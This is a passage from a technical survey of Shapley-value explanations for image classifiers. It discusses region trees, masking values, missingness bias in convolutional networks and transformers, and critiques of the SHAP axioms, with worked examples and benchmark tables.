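All three factors describe the merged part. The algorithm computes $\text{clr}^2$ by squaring the difference between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel and adding the squares.

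Suppose two patches of grass would form a 10-by-10-pixel square with a range of 10 in each of three colour channels. Their distance is $300\cdot100\cdot\sqrt{40}$, or about 190,000. If the square instead straddles a dog's outline and the range is 100 per channel, the distance is about 19 million, so the patches merge much later. But two large patches of grass that would form a 100-by-100-pixel square have a distance of 60 million, even with a colour range of only 10. The algorithm would therefore merge the small patches across the dog's outline before it merged the large patches of grass. The area factor keeps the tree balanced but causes some merges that ignore edges.

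*ShapBPT* tests the distance on 100 photographs with a budget of 100 passes. It measures only localisation, using intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highest-ranked pixels and the object's outline divided by the total area they cover. Leaving colour out of the distance lowered the best score by 24 percent, and leaving out the perimeter lowered it by 4 percent.

### ShapBPT's experiments

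The main comparison covers seven tasks:

| Experiment | Images | Model |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 574 ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 |
| E2 | The same 574 | Artificial score: visible share of the object |
| E3 | 621 ImageNet photographs | SwinViT, a vision transformer |
| E4 | 274 photographs from MS-COCO | YOLO11s, an object detector |
| E5 | 400 portraits from CelebA | Convolutional network for facial features |
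| E6 | 280 photographs of hazelnuts | Anomaly detector |
| E7 | 593 ImageNet photographs | ViT-B/16 |

ShapBPT, Partition SHAP on the axis-aligned tree and LIME were each run with 100, 500 and 1,000 passes and scored on insertion, deletion and two measures of overlap with the object's outline. ShapBPT did better than the axis-aligned tree on average, and with 100 passes it already beat most of the other methods. On E1, however, the axis-aligned tree did slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion and worse on deletion.

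Half of the scores measure how well a map matches the object's outline, and a tree built from colours and edges does well on these whether or not the model uses the whole object. The statistical tests also provide less support than they seem to, because they show that the methods in an experiment don't all have the same average score but don't test ShapBPT against the axis-aligned tree. The comparison with LIME is uneven too, since LIME had only five passes per region.

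An appendix repeats E2 with budgets from 100 to 2,000 passes in steps of 100. The axis-aligned tree needed a much larger budget to match ShapBPT's scores. Both trees have the same exact Owen values in E2, so the comparison measures only how fast the search finds an object with a clear outline.

Twenty graduate students also ranked four heat maps by how much each one helped them understand the prediction. Each student saw the same four pictures: a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench.

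| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Axis-aligned tree | 6% | 3.24 |

Only ShapBPT's lead over the axis-aligned tree was clearly significant (p = 0.00008). The p-values for its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME were 0.079 and 0.092. The 80 rankings cover only four pictures, and the students had no way to check whether a map matched the model's behaviour. They said they liked ShapBPT's maps because they were crisp and free of noise, which is not evidence that the maps are faithful.

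### Regions based on the model

Regions based on colour may not match the parts of an image that the model treats as a unit. For example, a segmentation algorithm may split a black-and-white dog into several regions even though the classifier treats it as one object. Two methods therefore use the model itself to define the regions.

In 2023, Cafagna and colleagues derived regions from the activations of OFA, a model that captions pictures and answers questions about them. They factorised the activations in the last layer of its image-processing network into about ten recurring patterns. Each pattern became a region, and one further region covered whatever was left over. They scored each masked image by how similar in meaning its caption was to the caption of the original image. With 11 regions there are only 2,048 coalitions, so Kernel SHAP could evaluate all of them.

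Fourteen researchers rated explanations of 40 images from 1 (best) to 5. Semantic regions scored better than square patches on detail (2.18 against 2.46) and satisfaction (2.32 against 2.51), but not on completeness (2.50 against 2.48). The differences were small, and the raters agreed only weakly. In about 10 percent of cases, the two kinds of region led to noticeably different explanations, although the model and the estimator were the same.

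O-Shap, by Zhou and colleagues, uses the model's scores to build a tree for Owen values. It first uses edge detection to split the picture into small segments. It then runs the model on each segment alone, with everything else masked, and merges neighbours whose scores are similar. The tree usually has four or five levels.

The aim is to satisfy the positive $\mathcal{T}$-property, a consistency condition between levels which requires that a model that recognises a class in one part of an image also recognises it in the larger part that contains it. An axis-aligned tree can break this condition. For example, the model may recognise a dog in a rectangle that shows its face, but not in the next larger rectangle because of the added clutter.

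Zhou and colleagues' proof that their tree always satisfies the condition assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which isn't true of neural networks in general. Suppose two striped patches each get a high score for "zebra" alone but together look like a pedestrian crossing. O-Shap merges them because their scores are similar, but the merged segment no longer scores high for "zebra". The rule also doesn't help with the dog's head example. Each ear, the rest of the head and the grass all score 0 alone, so the rule treats merging an ear with the grass the same as merging it with the head.

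The experiments include five image datasets: brain scans, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet-S50, CelebA and PASCAL VOC. Explanation scores appear only for ImageNet-S50, where all measures compare the map with the marked object:

| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Overlap with the outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Match with the bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
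| F1 | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| AUC | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.587 |

O-Shap leads clearly on overlap, but plain SHAP leads by a larger margin on bounding boxes. The comparison with the axis-aligned and SLIC trees, which would isolate the effect of the tree, consists only of heat maps for six pictures. Zhou and colleagues list a faithfulness test based on hiding pixels among their measures but report no results for it.

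O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 3.65 for SHAP and 0.48 for h-Shap. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, O-Shap's running time grew faster with image size than SHAP's, although they say it grows more slowly. From 32 to 256 pixels a side, O-Shap's time rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds, while SHAP's rose from 1.64 to 4.19.

### Each masking value has its own correct answer

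Changing the masking value can change the exact Shapley values even when the regions stay the same. Suppose the dog's head example, in which the model needs the rest of the head (C) and at least one ear (A or B), describes grey masking. Suppose also that blurring leaves the ears recognisable but not the rest of the head, and that an inpainting model redraws the whole head whenever any part of it is visible.

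| Masking | Coalitions that score 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | C with at least one ear | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Blur | All that contain C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inpainting | All except the empty one | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All three rows are exact, so a larger budget would not bring them closer together.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes three main kinds of Shapley value by how they remove a feature. Baseline Shapley values replace it with a fixed reference value, such as grey or the dataset's mean colour. Marginal Shapley values average the model's output over values the feature takes elsewhere in the data. Conditional Shapley values average only over values that are plausible given the visible features. Inpainting is meant to approximate this.

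If a region already has the fixed colour used for masking, hiding it doesn't change the image, so its Shapley value is exactly zero. With black masking, a dog's black coat gets no credit even if the model depends on it. Mean-colour masking has the same problem with regions that have the mean colour.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) compares zero masking with masking values learned by an algorithm, on small pictures divided into an 8 by 8 grid. The Shapley values fell mainly on the background with zero masking and mainly on the objects with the learned values. The second result isn't necessarily more faithful, even though it looks more sensible, because a model can rely on the background.

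Inpainting produces more natural pictures than solid colours or blur, so *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it where plausible images are essential. But the explanation also depends on what the inpainting model adds. If it replaces a masked ear with another ear, the classifier's score stays the same, and the ear receives little attribution.

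Picard and colleagues found that with most of the usual masking values, the classifier still predicts some class confidently when the whole image is masked. If it gives a plain grey square a high score for "jigsaw puzzle", the explanation of a real jigsaw puzzle image has a smaller score difference to divide among the regions.

Many comparisons mix the effects of region choice and masking with those of the algorithm, because each method has its own usual way of choosing and masking regions. In *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025), LIME fills hidden regions with the image's mean colour, SOBOL (a method based on measures of statistical sensitivity) blurs them, and RISE blocks them out. If one of these methods performs better than another, the masking may be the reason.

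### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The masking colour matters especially for convolutional networks. They need a complete grid of pixels, so masked regions must be filled with something, and the network processes the fill as part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original object.

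This is a serious problem for Shapley values because they give so much weight to images that are mostly hidden. When regions are masked in black, an explanation of a ResNet-50's output may largely describe how the network reacts to black patches.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem. They turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and can process any number of tokens, so the software can leave out a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, ViT-S, its prediction stayed the same or switched to a related class, even with large parts of the picture missing.

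They then made LIME explanations with eight masking colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones. For the transformer, they agreed perfectly because the tokens for hidden regions were removed instead of coloured, so the choice of colour could have no effect.

Jain and colleagues provide better evidence with a second test, in which they removed the top-ranked regions and checked how soon the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, the network's own explanation did no better than a random one or one made for ViT-S, whereas on ViT-S the network's own explanation worked best. An occlusion test can therefore fail to tell a good explanation from a random one on a convolutional network but succeed on a transformer.

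Leaving out tokens requires access to the model's code, so the method no longer works with every model. The regions must also consist of whole patches. In a 224 by 224 pixel image with 14 patches per side, the axis-aligned tree first cuts between patches, at pixel 112, but its next cuts, at pixel 56, run through the middle of a patch. Partition SHAP would therefore need a tree over patches instead of pixels. For convolutional networks, another remedy is to train the model on images with missing patches. This greatly reduced the problem for ResNet-50, but the explanation then applies to the retrained model.

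Transformers lose much of this advantage if the software blacks out patches in the usual way. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, masked brain scans for the transformer ViT-B/16. Its predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. They corrected this without retraining the transformer by applying a linear formula to its logits:

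$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

The correction's parameters, $W$ and $b$, are fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked scan matches the original prediction for the complete scan. With this correction, showing the model only the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of its original confidence.

The correction needs only the logits, so it suits models that users can reach only through an online service. But it is also fitted on scans in which the mask hides the tumour, and the fitting pushes those predictions towards "tumour" even though "healthy" may be the right answer. The Shapley values then describe the transformer and its correction together, and they can give the tumour less credit than they would for the transformer alone.

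## Do the axioms behind SHAP lead to more faithful explanations?

The axioms don't reliably lead to better results on occlusion tests. They determine how an explanation divides the model's score among regions, while the deletion and insertion tests depend only on how it ranks the regions. On ordinary photographs, several methods that don't satisfy all the axioms beat Kernel SHAP on both tests. Kernel SHAP beats the same methods on grids of photographs, where the test adds up the attributions instead of using their ranking.

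### The argument for the axioms

Lundberg and Lee start from a uniqueness theorem. It covers all explanations that give each region a number and approximate the model's score by adding up the numbers of the visible regions. LIME produces explanations of this kind, as does DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through a network. Of all such explanations, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency for every model.

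Without the consistency axiom, an explanation could give a dog's ear less credit after a developer changed the model to rely more on the ear in every masked image. The Shapley values are also the best additive fit to the model under Kernel SHAP's weights.

Lundberg and Lee tested the theorem's importance by asking people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to divide credit. In one task, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between a patient's fever and cough. The score would have been 5 with only one of the symptoms and 0 with none. In another, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The profit depended on the best result. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. People's most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

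This is evidence that Shapley values match people's idea of fair credit, which is different from describing how a model's output changes when an input is removed. In the sickness example, both symptoms have positive Shapley values, but removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" includes an image experiment that resembles an occlusion test. It used each explanation of a handwritten-digit classifier to choose 20 percent of the pixels to mask so that an 8 would look like a 3, then measured the change in the log-odds. Methods closer to the Shapley values did better. But the test covered only 20 images and one pair of digits. The axioms also weren't the only difference between the methods, because the DeepLIFT versions explained the network's last linear layer while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained its output.

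### What the best fit guarantees

Exact Shapley values are guaranteed to predict the model's scores on masked images with the smallest average squared error of any additive explanation with the correct total. Each prediction adds the attributions of the visible regions to the score of the fully masked image, and the average is taken over coalitions drawn at random with Kernel SHAP's probabilities.

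The best fit can still have a large error, as the dog's head example showed. Which fit is best also depends on the weights. Without its penalty, LIME's regression gives the best fit under LIME's weights, so being the best fit favours Shapley values only if a user cares about coalitions in the proportions that Kernel SHAP uses. The axioms justify those proportions by fairness, which has little bearing on which masked images matter to a particular user.

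A deletion curve uses very few of these coalitions. A test that hides 50 regions one at a time produces 49 partly masked images. Together, these images have less than half a percent of the total weight in Kernel SHAP's regression, and about 98 percent of that share belongs to two of them, the one with a single region hidden and the one with a single region visible. The regression can therefore fit most of its weighted coalitions well and still be wrong about the images in the test.

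### Three regions and the order of removal

A small example shows that even exact Shapley values can give a poor order of removal. Regions A and B together add 1 to the score when both are visible and nothing otherwise. Region C adds 0.4 whatever else is visible. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the ranking is A, B, C. But once A is removed, removing B has no effect, while removing C lowers the score by 0.4.

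Deletion in that order lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Hiding A already removes the pair's contribution, so hiding B next doesn't lower the score further. The order A, C, B is better because it leaves 0.4, 0 and 0. For insertion, however, A, B, C is the best order because it completes the pair by the second step, giving scores of 0, 1 and 1.4.

Now suppose that either A or B is enough to add the full 1. The Shapley values are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, but the results reverse. The table gives the areas under the curves for both models, with three equal steps.

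| Order | Deletion, both needed | Insertion, both needed | Deletion, one enough | Insertion, one enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Shapley ranking) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| A, C, B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| C, A, B | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

When the model needs both regions, the Shapley ranking wins on insertion and loses on deletion, and the reverse is true when one region is enough. A larger budget can't fix this, because the values are already exact and no single ranking is best on both tests for either model.

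The attributions in this example also leave out information. A model whose score drops by 1 when A disappears gets the same three attributions as a model whose score doesn't change.

If each region contributes a fixed amount to the model's output and all regions are the same size, the Shapley ranking is guaranteed to be the best for both the deletion and insertion tests, because each step removes or adds the largest remaining contribution. But in that case, hiding one region at a time gives the same ranking, and so does LIME without its penalty.

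Ra-NEM, presented in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, instead searches for the order directly by learning a ranking that optimises the insertion and deletion areas. It scored significantly better than the other methods in the comparison, including RISE. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* points out that scores from a perturbation method can serve as an insertion order without having been learned for that purpose. Ra-NEM's advantage therefore comes partly from being trained to optimise the same measures used to test it. Its ranking also doesn't show how much of the model's score each region accounts for.

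### Which axioms affect an occlusion score?

Multiplying every attribution by ten breaks the efficiency axiom but leaves the ranking unchanged. Deletion, insertion and muFidelity scores stay the same, and only infidelity gets worse.

Breaking symmetry, by giving two interchangeable regions unequal credit, also affects the test only if it moves one of them past a third region in the ranking. Swapping the two leaves every score on the curve unchanged, because they make the same change to every coalition.

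RISE shows the model random parts of an image and gives each region the average score of the masked images in which that region is visible. Suppose the dog picture has a fourth region, grass, that never affects the score, and each region is visible with probability 1/2. RISE gives the head 3/4, each ear 1/2 and the grass 3/8. These values rank the regions correctly, even though the dummy axiom requires 0 for the grass and the values add up to 2.125 instead of 1.

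This is because, with independent masks like these, RISE ranks regions by their Banzhaf values. A region's Banzhaf value is its average change to the score with all coalitions weighted equally, whereas the Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally. Banzhaf values satisfy the symmetry, linearity and dummy axioms, and fail only efficiency. RISE's actual masks are smooth, so neighbouring regions tend to appear together and the relationship is only approximate. Even so, a deletion test between RISE and Kernel SHAP compares two ways of weighting coalitions much more than it compares a method that satisfies the axioms with one that doesn't.

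RISE gives the grass 3/8 instead of zero, which does matter when a test or a reader adds up attributions. The 3/8 would count as positive evidence for "dog", although the grass has no effect.

### Kernel SHAP beside methods without the axioms

Danese and colleagues provide the most direct comparison on photographs. Besides RISE and LIME, they tested two methods that measure how strongly showing or hiding a region affects the score. Sobol divides the variance of the scores, and HSIC measures the statistical dependence between masks and scores. The grid column gives the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph in a grid of four.

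| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | muFidelity, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 | muFidelity, VGG16 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.397 | 0.117 | 0.557 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.635 | 0.388 | 0.627 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.382 | 0.115 | 0.675 | 0.386 | 0.280 |
| Sobol | 0.111 | 0.667 | 0.455 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.477 | 0.686 |
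| HSIC | 0.109 | 0.674 | 0.448 | 0.100 | 0.604 | 0.470 | 0.787 |

Kernel SHAP has the worst deletion and insertion scores of the five methods on both networks. muFidelity should suit it better, because that test sums attributions over random sets of patches. On muFidelity, Kernel SHAP roughly ties with LIME and RISE but is clearly behind Sobol and HSIC. Sobol's lead is especially surprising because it measures influence in either direction, so it can rank a region highly for lowering the score.

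On the grids, Kernel SHAP scores highest and RISE scores barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. This fits the grass example, since RISE gives positive values to regions that contribute nothing. It is useful here for a value of zero to mean no contribution, although HSIC scores fairly close to Kernel SHAP without satisfying all the axioms.

In the table, LIME leads Kernel SHAP by about 8 percentage points on insertion minus deletion on each network, but this doesn't prove that the axioms make rankings worse. Both methods fit a linear regression to images with random superpixels hidden. When Pihlgren and Främling gave both formulas the same regions and samples, the average difference was at most 0.4 points. Their SHAP formula only approximates Kernel SHAP, but the gap in the table is twenty times as large and probably comes from other settings, such as the superpixels, the masking value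 or how each method draws its samples.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares Kernel SHAP and LIME with 80 superpixels each, and Kernel SHAP does slightly better. Its two pixel-flipping scores are 6.26 and 5.81 against LIME's 6.37 and 5.99, where lower is better, and its highest-ranked pixel falls on the object more often (0.965 against 0.926). But Kernel SHAP used 2,208 samples and LIME only 1,000, so the difference may not come from the Shapley kernel.

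SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the image, did better than both on pixel flipping (6.05 and 5.17) but hit the object less often (0.789). SmoothGrad assigns values to single pixels, which helps in a test that removes pixels. Kernel SHAP's pixel-flipping scores were close to those of the plain gradient, 6.33 and 5.91.

### Kernel SHAP in wider benchmarks

In the LATEC benchmark by Klein and colleagues, Kernel SHAP ranks 14.3 out of 17 on average across the faithfulness metrics for images, just ahead of LIME at 14.7. It ranks 16th on both insertion and deletion, and last on infidelity. Its regression minimises an error closely related to infidelity, so the last place is probably due to its tiny sampling budget.

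DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients, two other methods that approximate Shapley values, have the best average ranks in the same benchmark, at 4.8 and 5.9. Both use the network's internals. The simpler methods they extend, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, each average 7.5. DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients may rank better because they also average over several reference inputs, so the results are not clear evidence for the axioms. Klein and colleagues advise against expecting different SHAP methods to perform alike.

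Kernel SHAP does better on point clouds than on photographs, which have more input dimensions. Its average rank on point clouds is 7.0 out of 14, while LIME has the best average, 5.2. The improvement is consistent with an estimation problem that grows with the number of inputs, but Kernel SHAP still shows no advantage over LIME.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* shows that deletion and insertion also conflict in practice for other explanation methods. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along an adaptive path, has the best deletion score (0.038) but ranks seventh on insertion (0.279). Interactions like those between A and B are one possible reason. Another is that Grad-CAM highlights broad areas, while the gradient methods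 can pick out single pixels.

The two benchmarks give conflicting evidence on how far such rankings generalize. Klein and colleagues found that most methods' ranks changed little between datasets and networks, whereas *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* found that the order depended strongly on the network and how it was trained. Occlusion, the only method in that study that treats the model as a black box, ranked first overall on CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, but not on the other two networks. Kernel SHAP's rank on one network is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another.

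### How weaker symmetry can improve a score

Partition SHAP scores better than Kernel SHAP in most of the deletion and insertion comparisons, although its symmetry axiom applies to very few pairs of pixels. Giving up symmetry can even help. Suppose the picture of the dog's head also has a patch of grass that adds 0.1 to the model's score whatever else is visible. Each ear has a Shapley value of 1/6, so the Shapley ranking is head, ear A, ear B, grass. With a tree that first separates the grass and then ear B, the Owen value of ear B is 0, so it ranks below the grass.

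| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley: C, A, B, D | 0.213 | 0.638 |
| Owen: C, A, D, B | 0.188 | 0.663 |

The Owen ranking scores higher on both tests. Once the head and one ear are visible, the second ear adds nothing, so the grass should come next. Shapley values give both ears equal credit and rank them next to each other, but a method scores higher on a ranking test if it places redundant regions later. The Owen values do this only because the tree happens to separate the ears. If the ears were siblings, each would get 1/4 and the ranking would match the Shapley ranking.

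Partition SHAP's lead probably comes less from this effect than from its larger budgets and its ability to split important areas finely. The published heat maps also lack some of the properties in the theorems. Kernel SHAP satisfies symmetry and the dummy axiom only approximately until its estimates converge, and Partition SHAP can break the dummy axiom in any rectangle it leaves unsplit. So a comparison at ordinary budgets tests the estimators much more than their axioms.

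### Do Shapley values answer the right question?

Some critics object even to exact Shapley values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game doesn't match the purposes for which people use Shapley values. It argues mathematically that turning feature importance into a game introduces properties that people may not expect from an explanation. It also argues that Shapley values fall short of established accounts of what people want from explanations.

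Shapley values are identical for the model in which A and B are both needed and the model in which either is enough, so they can't be used to work out which region to hide to change the prediction. They can be used to divide the score change among the regions, for a stated masking value and set of regions. The paper accepts their use in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

Another line of criticism compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. An irreducible rule-based explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction and that loses this guarantee if any feature is dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives functions for which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley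 Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions (functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs) of any number of variables.

A similar conflict can arise with masked images. Suppose a model scores 1 for "dog" whenever the dog's face (A) is visible. With the face hidden, a collar (B) alone also scores 1, but adding a litter tray (C) lowers the score to 0. The tray alone and the fully masked image both score 0. The face guarantees the prediction whatever else is visible, and no set of regions without it does, so the face is the only relevant region. Yet the Shapley values are 5/6 for the face, 1/3 for the collar and −1/6 for the tray.

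Whether the collar's 1/3 is misleading depends on the question. The collar isn't needed to guarantee the prediction for the full picture, but it does affect the score when the face is hidden, and an occlusion test depends on that effect. After hiding the face, a deletion test should hide the collar next. If it hides the tray instead, only the collar remains visible and the score rises back to 1. The Shapley ranking avoids this mistake, while the logical explanation doesn't rank the collar against the tray.

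Shapley values and relevance can conflict only when revealing a region can lower the score. If the score is always 0 or 1 and revealing a region never lowers it, a region has a non-zero Shapley value exactly when it belongs to an irreducible explanation. This is because any region that sometimes raises the score completes a set that guarantees the prediction, and an irreducible explanation within that set must include the region. The dog's head example meets this condition, and all three of its regions are relevant. Image models don't always meet it, because real images can contain distractors that lower the score.

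*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that any tool based on Shapley values is fundamentally flawed, and suggests that one cause is counting sets of features that should be disallowed. Owen values leave out some sets, but a tree chooses which ones based on where the features are in the image. If the first cut separates the face from the collar and tray, the Owen values are 1 for the face, 1/4 for the collar and −1/4 for the tray, so the collar still gets credit.

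The proofs show that a feature with a Shapley value of zero can still be relevant in this logical sense. They don't show how often this problem occurs in image networks, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common functions with this problem are.

### Do symmetry and the dummy axiom suit images?

Zhou and colleagues, who developed O-Shap, argue that symmetry and the dummy axiom don't suit images. Few pairs of pixels meet the condition for symmetry, but that doesn't make the axiom wrong. It allows pixels that look alike to have different Shapley values if their effects differ.

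The dummy axiom applies only to a pixel that changes nothing in any coalition, so it doesn't support their objection that redundant pixels would get about zero even if the model needs them as a group. Suppose a convolutional filter responds when at least three of four pixels are visible. Hiding one pixel when all four are visible has no effect, but revealing a third pixel when two are visible turns the filter on. Each pixel comes third in a quarter of all orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/4.

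Zhou and colleagues' condition is also narrower than the axiom. It checks a pixel only against subsets of its own group and leaves out coalitions in which other regions are visible. If the dog's ears were a group, the condition would count each ear as having no effect, because no combination of ears alone raises the score. However, an ear does raise the score once the rest of the head is visible, and its Shapley value is 1/6.

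Zhou and colleagues also say that strongly related parts of an object can cancel each other's contributions when Shapley values treat them separately. But redundancy alone doesn't cause cancellation. If either half of a phone is enough for the model to recognise it, each half gets half the credit and the total stays the same. With thousands of redundant pixels, each share becomes tiny and the object can look pale in a heat map. Using larger regions or a different colour scale can make the object visible again without changing the axioms.
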